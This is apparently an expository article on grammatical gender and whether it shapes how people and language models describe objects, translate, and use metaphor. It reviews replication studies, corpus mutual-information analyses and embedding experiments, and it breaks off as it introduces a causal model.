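# Grammatical gender and gender bias in language models: descriptions, translation and metaphor

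## Grammatical gender, social gender and the claim that links them

The German word for "bridge", *die Brücke*, is feminine, and the Spanish word, *el puente*, is masculine. Nothing about bridges explains the difference. Both languages assign every noun to a class called "masculine" or "feminine", or, in German, "neuter". This class is the noun's grammatical gender.

Psychologists and linguists have long argued over whether these classes affect anything beyond grammar, and the argument now includes language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce more of it. If a Spanish speaker, or a model trained on Spanish text, tends to call a bridge sturdy where a German counterpart would call it elegant, then an arbitrary feature of grammar has changed how a thing is described. Because people often describe one another by comparison with things, that feature might also affect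 how a person comes across.

### Agreement

In *Number of Genders*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, Corbett says a language has gender only if other words change their form depending on the type of noun they go with. In otherwise identical Russian sentences about something that lay on the table, the past-tense verb is *ležal* for a magazine (*žurnal*), *ležala* for a book (*kniga*) and *ležalo* for a letter (*pis'mo*).

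This matching is called agreement, and it involves articles, adjectives and pronouns as well as verbs. *Beyond She and He* (Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues, 2025) gives a French example: *La lectrice a été captivée par le nouveau livre*, "The (female) reader was captivated by the new book." The article and participle that agree with *lectrice* are feminine because the reader is a woman, while the article and adjective that agree with *livre* are masculine because *livre* is a masculine noun. French grammar applies the same agreement rules to both nouns, and much of the later confusion starts there.

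A language can have separate words for males and females without having grammatical gender. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has one word for "boy" and another for "girl", but no other word changes to match them, so it has no gender on Corbett's test. A noun's ending doesn't establish its gender either. Russian *djadja*, "uncle", ends in *-a* like many feminine nouns but takes masculine agreement.

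A noun's gender depends partly on its meaning and partly on its form, according to Corbett's *Systems of Gender Assignment*. In Kannada, a language of southern India, meaning determines the gender of nearly all nouns. Nouns for men are masculine, nouns for women are feminine, and almost everything else is neuter. In Russian, meaning determines the gender of words like "uncle" and "sister", but not of words for furniture or vehicles. *Avtomobil'* and *mašina* both mean "car", but the first is masculine and the second is feminine, while *taksi*, "taxi", is neuter. For most such nouns, the set of case endings they take predicts their gender.

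Corbett reports that in every language with a carefully studied gender system, rules predict the gender of at least 85 percent of nouns, although linguists often call the gender of nouns for things arbitrary. In Russian those rules mostly concern the form of the word, so a noun's gender can be fairly predictable even though it is arbitrary with respect to the thing named. In other languages the thing itself can matter. Bininj Gun-Wok, spoken in northern Australia, has a "vegetable" gender that includes plants and their products. If a language's feminine nouns happened to name smaller or more delicate objects, people would describe those objects differently regardless of grammar. Anyone who attributes a difference in adjectives to grammatical gender has to rule this out.

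### Gendered, pronoun-marking and genderless languages

Of the 257 languages in Corbett's sample, 145 have no gender, 50 have two genders, 26 have three and 36 have four or more. For questions about men, women and machine translation, dividing languages by where they mark gender is more useful.

Spanish nouns have gender, whether they name things or people, and articles and adjectives agree with them. French, German, Italian and Russian are similar. English marks gender mainly on pronouns, so "the teacher" can be a man or a woman until someone says "he" or "she". Turkish and Finnish don't mark gender even on pronouns, and Finnish *hän* means both "he" and "she".

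The labels for these types vary. Corbett counts English as having a gender system, though an unusually limited one, because he treats the choice between "he" and "she" as agreement. Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues (2019), in *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*, call English a "natural gender language", and Jäggi and colleagues prefer "conceptual gender language". Basque is another borderline case. Gygax and colleagues class it as a genderless language with a few traces of gender, whereas Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, say it has no gender.

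Speakers of a genderless language can still talk about men and women. Basque has *mutil* for "boy" and *emakume* for "woman", and Murillo and colleagues point out that it also has separate words for a male schoolteacher (*maisu*) and a female one (*andereño*). But Basque speakers can name most occupations without specifying the person's gender. Someone translating into Spanish usually has to add a gender that the original didn't give.

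English speakers can also treat a thing as though it had a gender. *Is That “Mr.” or “Ms.” Lemon?*, a study of grammatical gender and the perception of household smells, mentions the familiar case of calling a ship "she". English speakers can choose whether to do this, but Spanish grammar requires the masculine article in *el puente* ("the bridge").

### Tables, teachers and sentries

Social gender is the gender of a person, together with the stereotypes attached to it. Jäggi and colleagues make a finer distinction between a person's own gender, which includes identity, appearance, social role and body, and the gender contained in the meaning of a word. "Nun" means a woman by definition, while "nurse" brings a woman to mind for many readers only because of a stereotype.

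How grammatical gender relates to social gender depends on the noun. Inanimate nouns, which name things or ideas, can have a grammatical gender even though what they name has no sex. In Spanish, for example, *la mesa* ("the table") is feminine and *el despacho* ("the desk") is masculine. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) argue in *ConGA*, a set of guidelines for marking gender in English and Italian texts, that the gender of such nouns is purely a matter of form, so it makes sense to evaluate gender bias only on words for animate beings. That seems right for a single noun, since translating "the table" as *la mesa* does women no harm. But it also means that anyone who thinks the gender of "bridge" can lead to social bias needs to explain how the gender of a word for a thing leads to bias about people.

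The gender of most nouns for people varies with the person. In French, a male teacher is *l'enseignant* and a female teacher is *l'enseignante*. Sometimes the noun keeps its form and only the words around it change. In Italian, an old male teacher is a *vecchio insegnante* and an old female teacher is a *vecchia insegnante*. These nouns cause trouble in translation from English. "I am a nurse" becomes either *Io sono un infermiere* or *Io sono un'infermiera*, and the English doesn't indicate which. Rescigno and colleagues note that the problem arises even without a noun, since translating "I am happy" requires a choice between *contento* and *contenta*.

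Masculine forms of these nouns also have a gender-neutral use. French *lecteurs* can mean male readers, readers of both sexes, or readers whose gender is unknown. The masculine form alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the people in a French text are men.

Fixed-gender person nouns keep the same grammatical gender whoever they refer to. In French, *une sentinelle* ("a guard") is feminine even when the guard is a man, *la personne* ("the person") is always feminine, and *l'individu* ("the individual") is always masculine. Jäggi and colleagues observe that a French speaker can conceal someone's gender by saying *une personne* and then using *elle* ("she"). The pronoun agrees with the noun, so it doesn't reveal the person's gender.

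Agreement of this sort doesn't always hold, though. German *das Mädchen*, "the girl", is neuter, and so are the words close to it. But Gygax and colleagues point out that a sentence later, a speaker may refer to the same girl with either the neuter *es* or *sie*, "she". The farther a pronoun is from the noun, the more likely it is to match the person's gender instead of the noun's.

Gygax and colleagues advise researchers to keep nouns like these out of experiments on grammatical gender, because they are exceptions to the way gender systems normally work. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) instead used such nouns to build a test of image generators. They looked for nouns whose grammatical gender contradicts the stereotype, such as a feminine word for a guard, and excluded pairs like German *der Doktor* and *die Doktorin*, where each gender has its own form. Both decisions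 are reasonable, because an exceptional noun is a poor guide to ordinary nouns but lets a researcher vary the grammar without changing the sort of person described.

A result about one of these kinds of noun doesn't carry over to another. A translation system that turns every English "nurse" into the feminine *infermiera* is treating all nurses as women, but it may have no tendency to treat tables as womanly in a language where the word for "table" is feminine.

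### How a model learns which words go together

A language model learns about words from text, not from experience of the things they name. The basic idea is that you can tell a good deal about a word's meaning from the words near it. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), starts with simple counts. Within four words on either side of "cherry" in Wikipedia, "pie" appears 442 times and "computer" twice. For "digital", the counts are 5 for "pie" and 1,670 for "computer", and for "information" they are 5 and 3,325. These counts give each word a list of numbers, and a list that represents a word in this way is called a word embedding.

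Lists can be compared. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists $v$ and $w$, treated as arrows in space:

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator divides this sum by the lists' lengths as vectors, so that common words don't look similar to everything just because their counts are large. With counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information", close to the maximum of 1, and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

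In practice the lists are shorter, between 50 and 1,000 numbers, and a program learns them by trial and error. One well-known method, word2vec, starts by giving every word random numbers, then works through a body of text. When it reaches "apricot jam", it changes the numbers for "apricot" and "jam" to make them more alike, and makes the numbers for "apricot" less like those for a few words picked at random, such as "Tolstoy". After enough text, words with similar neighbours have similar numbers.

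Large language models grew out of the same idea. They learn by predicting the next word in a text, and each prediction is checked against the actual word. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, describes them as a generalization of the older methods, with embeddings at the bottom that serve as the model's vocabulary. An older embedding gives "mouse" the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the computer device, while a large language model adjusts its representation to the sentence. This matters for figures of speech, because the model could in principle represent a bridge over a river differently from a person who acts as a bridge.

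Boleda also notes that models absorb the prejudices in their training text and often amplify them. Grammatical gender could lead to such bias in at least two ways. Spanish writers might choose different adjectives for things with masculine nouns, and the model would copy that habit. Grammatical agreement alone might also be enough. *Puente* ("bridge") appears with *el*, *un* and masculine adjective forms, as does *hombre* ("man"). *Mesa* ("table") and *mujer* ("woman") both appear with *la*, *una* and feminine forms. A model that represents words by the words around them could therefore place *puente* slightly closer to words for men, even if no writer ever thought of a bridge as manly.

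### The claim in four premises

The claim comes from *What an Elegant Bridge* (Mihaylov and Shtedritski, 2024), which found that the adjectives a language model gives a noun partly reveal the noun's grammatical gender. An earlier experiment, in which German and Spanish speakers described objects such as bridges, inspired the study. In their discussion, Mihaylov and Shtedritski suggest that the association could be important when models describe people in terms of objects or objects in terms of people, "where traits of these objects are transferred to the human". Machine translation of such phrases might then lose meaning or introduce bias.

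That is a conjecture, and they word it as one. Their experiments dealt with nouns and adjectives, and they tested neither translations nor metaphors. It is also several claims at once, which can be separated:

1. Descriptions of things follow grammatical gender. People who use a gendered language describe a thing in more masculine terms if its noun is masculine and in more feminine terms if its noun is feminine.
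2. Language models learn this pattern from text and reproduce it.
3. The pattern alters translations, so that a description changes when the noun's gender changes from one language to the next.
4. The pattern passes to people through metaphor (calling a person a bridge, say) and through personification, which means speaking of a thing, animal or idea as if it were a person.

The first premise is a form of the neo-Whorfian hypothesis, named after the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who argued that the language people speak influences how they think. Under this premise, a noun's gender *causes* speakers to think of the thing it names differently and so to describe it differently. A correlation between gender and description in written text would be a weaker finding, because the things that feminine nouns name might differ from those that masculine nouns name.

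The second premise is independent of the first. Agreement might teach a model to associate bridges with men even if Spanish speakers have no such association. Speakers might also have the association but rarely put it in writing, which would leave a model little to learn from.

The third premise is difficult to support because a translation has to follow its source text. If the German text says that a bridge is elegant, a competent system will produce the Spanish word for "elegant", whatever it associates with *puente*. The association could affect the translation only if it were strong enough to override the source, or if the source left a choice, such as an adjective with two possible translations. The familiar evidence about nurses and engineers doesn't support the premise, since it concerns nouns for people.

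The fourth premise covers both metaphor and personification, which work rather differently. If someone writes that a grandmother was the bridge between two families, the metaphor means that she connected them. For the claim to hold, the metaphor would also have to make her seem a bit more elegant in German and a bit sturdier in Spanish, and it isn't obvious why it would do either. Personification doesn't depend on such associations. Death is feminine in Spanish (*la muerte*) and masculine in German (*der Tod*), and a writer who makes Death a character has to use pronouns and adjectives of one gender or the other. Grammatical agreement alone can therefore make the character a woman in Spanish and a man in German, even if the first two premises are false.

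## Whether speakers describe objects by their grammatical gender

The best-known evidence that speakers describe objects by their grammatical gender comes from *Sex, Syntax, and Semantics*, a 2003 book chapter by the psychologists Lera Boroditsky, Lauren Schmidt and Webb Phillips. They reported asking native speakers of German and Spanish to describe, in English, objects whose names have opposite genders in the two languages. "Key" is masculine in German (*der Schlüssel*) and feminine in Spanish (*la llave*), and German speakers called keys "hard" and "heavy" while Spanish speakers called them "lovely" and "intricate". "Bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish, and German speakers described bridges with words like "elegant" while Spanish speakers used words like "sturdy".

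The design has two strengths. Each object's noun is masculine in one group's language and feminine in the other's, so a difference between the groups can't come from feminine nouns happening to name daintier things. Everyone also answered in English, so no article on the page showed a noun's gender.

The chapter gives only a short summary of the experiment and some sample adjectives. Fatemi, Mertins and Schroeder (2025), in *The influence of grammatical gender on cognition*, point out that the chapter contains no statistical analysis, and Mickan, Schiefke and Stefanowitsch (2014), in *Key is a llave is a Schlüssel*, call the experiment "widely-cited but never fully published". Readers therefore can't tell whether "hard" keys and "elegant" bridges were typical answers or the most striking few among hundreds.

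Toshi Konishi had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a less direct measure. Konishi asked university students in Germany and Mexico to rate nouns on scales between opposite adjectives, such as "weak" and "strong". Ratings on many such scales mostly vary along three dimensions: how good, how active and how potent the thing seems, where "potent" roughly means large and strong. The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues found the same three dimensions in 21 languages.

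Researchers can look for masculinity in how people rate bridges without mentioning gender by asking about potency, which people associate with men. *A conceptual replication of an implicit test of grammatical gender effects* (Mahajan and Durgin, 2025) cites an American experiment in which participants gave a social role higher potency ratings when the description specified men and lower ones when it specified women.

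Konishi found that nouns got higher potency ratings from speakers of the language in which they were masculine. The effect was modest, at about 0.29 standard deviations among German speakers and 0.41 among Spanish speakers, judging from his published statistics. Participants also treated "negative" as a masculine trait, but they didn't rate masculine nouns as more negative. They did the task in their own languages, with a questionnaire that included the words for "man" and "woman", which could have made them think about gender.

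### Attempts to repeat the results

Mickan and colleagues tried twice to reproduce the adjective experiment. They first used a word association task, in which people give the words that a noun brings to mind. The second time, they used a primed lexical decision task, in which people see one word and then decide as fast as possible whether the next string of letters is a real word. People usually decide faster when the two words are related. If German speakers think of keys as masculine, seeing *Schlüssel* ("key") first should speed up their response to a stereotypically male adjective.

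Neither task showed the effect. Mickan and colleagues concluded that the original result was either a fluke or due to an undocumented detail of the procedure. They left open whether speakers ever take grammatical gender to mean male or female, but said any such effect is too weak for nouns to measurably prime adjectives.

In a related experiment, also from 2003, Phillips and Boroditsky used pictures instead of words. German and Spanish speakers rated how similar an object was to a man or a woman, and they gave higher ratings when the object's gender in their native language matched the person's. In 2022, Elpers, Jensen and Holmes published a preregistered replication with 375 people. Preregistration means that researchers publish their plan before they collect data, so they can't pick whichever analysis gives a positive result. The replication found no effect of grammatical gender among German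 and Spanish speakers. The only result that replicated came from English speakers who had learned invented noun classes during the experiment.

Mahajan and Durgin revisited Konishi's potency ratings. To avoid hand-picking favourable examples, they started with the 4,000 most frequent English nouns, used two translation services to translate each into German and Spanish, and kept those that were masculine in one language and feminine in the other. Removing a few unsuitable words, such as "pal", left 82 nouns. They recruited 240 native speakers of German or Spanish who were fluent in English, excluded inattentive raters by a rule fixed in advance, and analysed the ratings of the remaining 194.

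Masculine nouns scored very slightly lower on potency, whereas Konishi's hypothesis predicted that they would score higher. A Bayesian test, which compares how well rival hypotheses account for the data, gave odds of 24.5 to 1 against Konishi's hypothesis. To check whether something peculiar to German was masking an effect in Spanish, Mahajan and Durgin also collected ratings from 99 Americans who spoke only English. Neither the Spanish nor the German speakers' ratings differed from this baseline in the direction of the nouns' grammatical gender.

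Because that experiment was in English and Konishi's wasn't, Mahajan and Durgin ran a second one in German and Spanish, with Konishi's scales and 313 participants after exclusions. Half the questionnaires began with the words for "man", "woman" and "thing", to make gender as prominent as it might have been in 1993, and the other half ended with them. It made no difference, and the odds were 8 to 1 in favour of no effect, or 4.3 to 1 when they counted only the 28 nouns that Konishi had also used.

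This is strong evidence against Konishi's result but slightly less direct evidence about adjectives, because someone could describe bridges in more feminine terms, such as "pretty" or "graceful", without thinking them smaller or weaker. The Spanish ratings partly address this problem. Their main dimension contrasted soft, young, friendly and small with hard, old, unfriendly and large, which Mahajan and Durgin consider close to a gender stereotype. Grammatical gender didn't predict ratings on that dimension either.

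### Tasks that mention men and women

Some of the literature is less negative. In 2019, Samuel, Cole and Eacott reviewed 43 pieces of research with a total of 5,895 participants. They classed each result as supporting an effect of grammatical gender, mixed, or giving no support, and weighted it by the number of people tested. They found that 32 percent of the data supported an effect, 24 percent was mixed and 43 percent gave no support. Excluding one very large negative study raises support to 38 percent.

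Those averages conceal enormous differences between tasks. Here are the figures for seven of the eight kinds of task in the review:

| Task | What participants do | Share of all data | Support | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property judgment | Give adjectives for a thing, or rate it on scales | 37% | 3% | 23% |
| Voice choice | Choose a man's or woman's voice for a thing | 28% | 64% | 22% |
| Sex assignment | Call a thing male or female, or give it a human name | 12% | 66% | 26% |
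| Speeded sorting | Respond with keys that also stand for "male" and "female" | 9% | 11% | 56% |
| Priming | Judge a word or picture after seeing a prompt | 8% | 34% | 0% |
| Similarity | Rate how alike a thing and a man or woman are | 3% | 44% | 45% |
| Name memory | Memorise a man's or woman's name for a thing | 2% | 36% | 31% |

The claim about elegant bridges concerns descriptions, which have the least support of anything in the table. One of the negative results comes from a large study, Landor's doctoral thesis, in which about 600 speakers of gendered languages produced adjectives for objects. Other people then judged whether each adjective suited a male or a female voice, and their answers didn't correspond to the nouns' genders.

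Most of the support comes from voice choice and sex assignment tasks. Without them, the share of supportive data in the whole review falls from 32 to 11 percent.

Recent voice-choice studies still find an effect of grammatical gender. Chen and Faitaki (2024), in *Effects of the French grammatical gender system on bilingual adults' perception of objects*, had 140 adults place 32 objects on a slider between a masculine and a feminine voice. French speakers followed French grammar, whether or not they also spoke English. So did native English speakers who had learned French, regardless of their level of French, which makes it harder to attribute the result to growing up in France. An earlier study by Kurinski and Sera followed 50 beginners in Spanish through an academic year. After ten weeks of classes, their voice choices had started to move towards Spanish gender.

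There is no correct voice for a table, so French speakers can base their choice on the fact that *table* is feminine. In one voice-choice study by Almutrafi, 25 of the 30 participants later said they had used grammatical gender as a guide. Kurinski and Sera's students had even more reason to do so because they also had to name the same pictures in Spanish, including the articles. After ten weeks of learning which nouns take *el* and which take *la*, students can use this strategy whether or not the lessons have changed how they think about the objects.

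Defenders of these studies reply that people would always follow grammatical gender if they were just applying a rule, and they don't always follow it. Samuel and colleagues aren't convinced, because a participant might use grammar for one object, a sense that natural things are feminine for another and a private association for a third. They add that the strategy needn't be conscious, so asking people how they chose won't show whether they used it.

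In a study by Flaherty, Spanish-speaking adults and children aged eight to ten gave objects male or female names that matched the grammatical gender of the Spanish nouns, but children aged five to seven didn't. The younger children already spoke Spanish, but they may have needed more years of hearing nouns with their articles, or they may not yet have learned at school that the two kinds of noun are called "masculine" and "feminine".

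### Adjective studies that found an effect

A few studies have found an effect in descriptions, where the strategy is less tempting. In *Effects of Grammatical Gender on Object Description* (Semenuks, Phillips and colleagues, 2017), a later study from Boroditsky's group, speakers of French, German and Romanian gave more feminine English adjectives for nouns whose translations were mostly feminine. According to Samuel and colleagues, however, the effect appeared only after the researchers excluded each person's first adjective and analysed the second and third. People may have described the object itself first and relied on grammatical gender once they ran short of ideas.

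Fatemi and colleagues found the opposite order. They showed 74 German speakers pictures of everyday things and animals and asked for the first three adjectives that came to mind. Other German speakers then rated each adjective from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine). Adjectives for feminine nouns were rated 0.43 points more feminine than adjectives for masculine nouns, but the difference was statistically reliable only for the first adjective. Fatemi and colleagues take this as a sign that grammatical gender affects people's immediate associations.

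Their control group makes that hard to accept. They gave the same task to 65 speakers of Farsi, which has no grammatical gender, and sorted the answers by the German gender of each noun. The Farsi speakers' adjectives differed in the same direction, and by a larger margin of 0.66 points. German grammar can't have caused that difference, which more likely came from the choice of objects. The feminine nouns included the words for a flower, a duck and a cup, and the masculine ones included those for a bus, a tunnel and a dog. People might describe a flower in more feminine terms than a bus whatever language they speak.

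Fatemi and colleagues accept that their choice of nouns may have contributed to the Farsi result. They rely on finer comparisons. The order of the adjectives mattered in German but not in Farsi, and no pair of noun groups differed reliably in Farsi after they corrected for multiple tests. But they analysed the two languages separately, and a difference that is significant in one language but not in the other doesn't show that the languages differ. They would need to show that the German gap is larger than the Farsi gap, but their own estimates put the Farsi gap higher.

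A preprint, *The Influence of Grammatical Gender on Object Conceptualization Is Weak and Language-Dependent*, offers better evidence that grammatical gender affects how speakers describe objects. Its second experiment used nouns with opposite genders in French and German to separate the effect of gender from that of the objects themselves. One group supplied adjectives for the nouns, and another rated how masculine or feminine the adjectives were. French speakers showed no effect of gender, but German speakers showed a small one. The small effect remained in a third experiment, in which a new group of German speakers saw the nouns without their articles.

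Grammatical gender may have an effect on how German speakers describe objects. That would be puzzling, because Samuel and colleagues found more support in languages with two genders, like French (43 percent of the data), than in languages with three, like German (16 percent). Mahajan and Durgin also found no effect in German when they measured potency. A small effect that appears in later adjectives in one study, in first adjectives in another, and in German but not French in a third could be real, but chance could also produce such scattered results.

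In *Cognitive effects of grammatical gender in L2 acquisition of Spanish*, Locklear and Parker (2025) asked American students to choose from a set of stereotypically male and female adjectives the ones that best described various nouns. Some of the students spoke only English, and others had learned Spanish, either abroad or in the United States. For two groups of nouns, the students who spoke only English chose adjectives that matched the nouns' Spanish gender more often than the learners did. Locklear and Parker still see an effect of language experience, though not the one they expected. At the least, their result shows that a match between adjectives and grammatical gender doesn't imply that the speaker knows the grammar.

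Part of the explanation may be that people associate natural things with feminine qualities and artificial things with masculine ones, regardless of grammar. The preprint's participants did so, and earlier researchers had found the same among English speakers. Any list with more plants among its feminine nouns and more machines among its masculine nouns will therefore appear to show an effect of grammatical gender, even if grammar has no influence.

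### Two explanations of a gender effect

If some of these effects are real, they could arise in two ways. On the neo-Whorfian explanation, Spanish speakers imagine a bridge as somewhat masculine, so their idea of the object differs from a German speaker's. Alternatively, the word *puente* ("bridge") may bring men to mind slightly more readily because it shares its articles with *hombre* ("man"), without changing the speaker's idea of a bridge.

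Samuel and colleagues illustrate the second explanation with sunshine and ice cream. One easily brings the other to mind, but nobody concludes that they are alike. They also suspect that the names of the classes contribute to the effect. If English speakers thought of 3, 5, 7 and 9 as stranger than 2, 4, 6 and 8, the likely reason would be that they are called "odd" in English, which would tell us little about how people understand numbers. Spanish speakers could call their two classes "x" and "y" instead of "masculine" and "feminine" and still say *la mesa*.

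An association of this kind should be stronger when something in the task brings men and women to mind, and the review mostly supports this. Tasks that made sex or gender prominent gave support in 51 percent of the data, compared with 2 percent for tasks that didn't. Support was also more common for animals and other living things (50 percent) than for inanimate objects (27 percent). Associations carried by words should also be stronger when people use their gendered language, but support was about the same in gendered languages (29 percent) and ungendered ones (32 percent). These comparisons are rough because the features being compared tend to occur together, and nearly all the data from tasks with little gender content came from property judgments.

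Animals may be a special case. Imai and colleagues found that German speakers were more willing than Japanese speakers to accept false statements about an animal's sex-specific traits when those statements fitted the animal's grammatical gender. They found no similar effect for objects. Judgments about sex already make sense for an animal, unlike a bridge, so grammatical gender can influence them.

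In a replication by Elpers and colleagues, English speakers had a short training session on two invented articles, "sou" and "oos", each paired with a list that mixed people of one sex with objects. Their judgments of the objects then followed the invented classes. Elpers and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, since some could say what that was and such brief training is unlikely to have changed anyone's idea of a fork or a pencil. The result also fits a quickly learned association, but it's poor evidence that people had come to imagine the objects as male or female.

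Brain recordings don't distinguish between the explanations either. Boutonnet and colleagues recorded electrical activity while Spanish–English bilinguals judged how objects were related in meaning. They detected a response to grammatical gender even though gender was irrelevant to the task and didn't visibly affect the answers. Speakers apparently retrieve a noun's gender without trying to. This shows that they register when two nouns share a gender, not that they think of either object as womanly. The preprint's German effect is equally ambiguous. It persisted when the articles were removed, so it didn't depend on seeing *der* or *die* on the screen, but speakers could still associate a noun with its article after years of hearing them together.

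The second explanation would be enough for a language model, because the text it learns from contains the shared articles. For people, the two explanations predict different patterns in ordinary description. Someone who imagines bridges as masculine should call them sturdy even when nobody has mentioned men or women, whereas an association may have no effect until something prompts it. Property judgments come closest to ordinary description, and only 3 percent of their data supports an effect.

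## Whether gender causes the choice of adjectives in written text

An experiment with a few hundred participants could miss a weak tendency to describe things according to their grammatical gender. The tendency should be easier to find in Wikipedia, which contains millions of adjectives chosen by people who weren't taking part in a study of gender. Language models also learn from this kind of text, so if writers don't choose adjectives by grammatical gender, models can't learn to do so from their writing.

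In text, too, writers may choose different adjectives for feminine and masculine nouns simply because the nouns name different things. More data doesn't solve this problem, which Fatemi and colleagues' study of Farsi speakers revealed.

### Mutual information between gender and adjectives

Suppose you pick a noun at random from a Spanish text and have to guess the adjective that goes with it. Mutual information measures how much it helps, on average, to know the noun's gender. With $G$ for the gender and $A$ for the adjective, the formula is:

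$$\mathrm{MI}(G;A)=\sum_{g}\sum_{a}p(g,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(g,a)}{p(g)\,p(a)}$$

Here $p(g,a)$ is the share of noun–adjective pairs with gender $g$ and adjective $a$, and $p(g)\,p(a)$ is the share expected if gender and adjective were unrelated. If "old" is equally common with masculine and feminine nouns, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so "old" adds nothing to the total. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With two equally common genders, the maximum is 1 bit, reached when every adjective occurs with only one gender.

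Williams, Cotterell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, calculated this figure for Wikipedia in German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They first lemmatized the text, reducing each word to its dictionary form, so that Spanish *robusto* and *robusta* ("sturdy") counted as the same adjective. Otherwise the adjective endings would have revealed the noun's gender through agreement. Lemmatizing software makes mistakes, mostly with rare words, so they kept only the common adjectives that account for 90 percent of all adjective uses.

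For inanimate nouns, the mutual information ranged from 0.0225 bits in Polish to 0.0664 bits in Spanish. These values are small but statistically significant. Williams and colleagues shuffled the genders among the nouns 10,000 times, and in every language fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles gave a higher value than the real genders. They also found associations between a noun's gender and the verbs used with it. As a check, they tested whether gender was related to a noun's case or to its being singular or plural, where they expected no relationship, and got values below 0.001 bits.

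For animate nouns the figures were higher, from 0.0621 bits in Polish to 0.1316 in Italian. This is unsurprising because a noun for a person usually matches that person's gender, and writers describe men and women differently.

The result for inanimate nouns is far from enough to establish the neo-Whorfian hypothesis. Mutual information doesn't depend on which adjectives go with which gender. It would be the same whether Spanish writers called masculine things delicate and feminine things sturdy or did the reverse. It is also symmetric, so it can't show whether gender affects the choice of adjectives. Williams and colleagues make both points and leave open whether the association is related to stereotypes.

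Even the size of the association is uncertain, because the usual way of calculating mutual information tends to overestimate it. An adjective that appears only once in a sample appears with only one gender, so it seems to predict gender perfectly. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) repeated the analysis on smaller collections of text in seven languages, using an estimator that corrects for unseen and rare words. In Spanish, the estimate fell from 20.5 to 10.5 percent of the maximum possible, and in Italian, Polish and Portuguese it also fell by nearly half. Arabic, with the smallest sample, had the highest uncorrected figure (45 percent), as you'd expect if small samples inflate the estimate.

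The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages, including the four that Williams and colleagues had also studied. Their figures are probably less inflated, because they had millions of noun–adjective pairs and had already dropped rare adjectives.

### An analysis that found no association

Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, tried to predict an inanimate noun's gender from the words around it. Kann trained word embeddings on Wikipedia in nine languages: Bulgarian, French, Hebrew, Italian, Polish, Romanian, Russian, Slovak and Spanish. Kann then used a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, to predict from a noun's embedding whether the noun was masculine or feminine.

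When the surrounding words kept their endings, the classifier did up to 30 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. When Kann lemmatized them, so that Spanish *la llave bonita* ("the pretty key") became *el llave bonito*, the classifier did not do significantly better than that guess in any language, so nearly all the information about gender had come from agreement.

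Kann also looked in each set of embeddings for a single direction running from masculine to feminine. With the original Spanish text, the five most "feminine" test nouns were the words for star, wave, bag, island and letter, all of which are grammatically feminine. With lemmatized text, the five most "masculine" nouns included the words for bonfire, village, altitude and chair, which are also grammatically feminine.

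Kann concluded that grammatical gender doesn't influence how people use inanimate nouns, whereas Williams and colleagues found a relationship in every language they tested. The two results are compatible if the relationship is weak, because a difference of a few hundredths of a bit can be detectable across millions of adjectives and still be useless for guessing a particular noun's gender. Kann's failure to predict gender is therefore good evidence that any association is weak, but poor evidence that there is none. The test also used a short list of everyday nouns, and although no correlation in lemmatized text was statistically significant, one for the Russian embeddings was 0.42, which isn't small.

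### How meaning can produce the correlation

An association between gender and adjectives can arise even if no writer considers gender. In a hypothetical language with two genders and two adjectives, "strong" and "soft", half the nouns name tools and half name fabrics. Three in four nouns for tools are masculine, compared with one in four of those for fabrics. Writers choose "strong" for 80 percent of tools and 20 percent of fabrics, whatever the noun's gender.

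Since tools and fabrics are equally numerous, three quarters of the masculine nouns are tools and three quarters of the feminine nouns are fabrics. The share of each gender that writers describe as "strong" is therefore:

$$\text{masculine: } 0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.2=0.65$$

$$\text{feminine: } 0.25\times0.8+0.75\times0.2=0.35$$

In this language, "strong" goes with 65 percent of masculine nouns and 35 percent of feminine ones, and the mutual information is about 0.07 bits, about as high as the Spanish figure from Wikipedia. But if the word for "hammer" changed from feminine to masculine, people would call hammers strong exactly as often as before. Anyone who looked only at genders and adjectives would wrongly think that the language makes its speakers see masculine things as strong.

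In this example, meaning is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together even though neither affects the other. Whether it is one in real languages depends on whether a noun's meaning is at all related to its gender.

A noun's meaning is often related to its gender, as Williams, Blasi and colleagues (2019) found in *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems*. To measure meaning without influence from a gendered language's own grammar, they used embeddings from languages where nouns for things have no gender: English, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Turkish. The embedding of the Turkish word for "bridge", for example, can't reflect the Spanish article *el*. For each of 18 gendered languages, they found the combination of numbers in these embeddings that best matched the genders of three quarters of the nouns, then tested it on the remaining quarter.

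Of the 90 pairings of 18 gendered languages with five sources of meaning, 55 showed a statistically significant correlation between gender and meaning. Slovak, Croatian and Ukrainian showed none, perhaps because the researchers had relatively few nouns for them. The genders of inanimate nouns are therefore not entirely arbitrary, and in many languages meaning could contribute to the correlation between gender and adjective choice. This result also makes Kann's less conclusive. If Turkish embeddings can help to predict Spanish or French gender, then embeddings from lemmatized Spanish or French ought to help too, given enough nouns.

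### A model that holds meaning constant

Stańczak, Du and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, tried to separate the effect of gender on adjective choice from that of meaning. In their causal model, a noun's meaning can affect both its gender and the adjectives used with it, and its gender can also affect the adjectives. The neo-Whorfian hypothesis depends on this last effect, but mutual information between gender and adjectives combines the influence of all three.

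To isolate the third arrow, you have to ask which adjectives people would use if every noun kept its meaning but had a gender that you chose. The formula for this comes from work on causation by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

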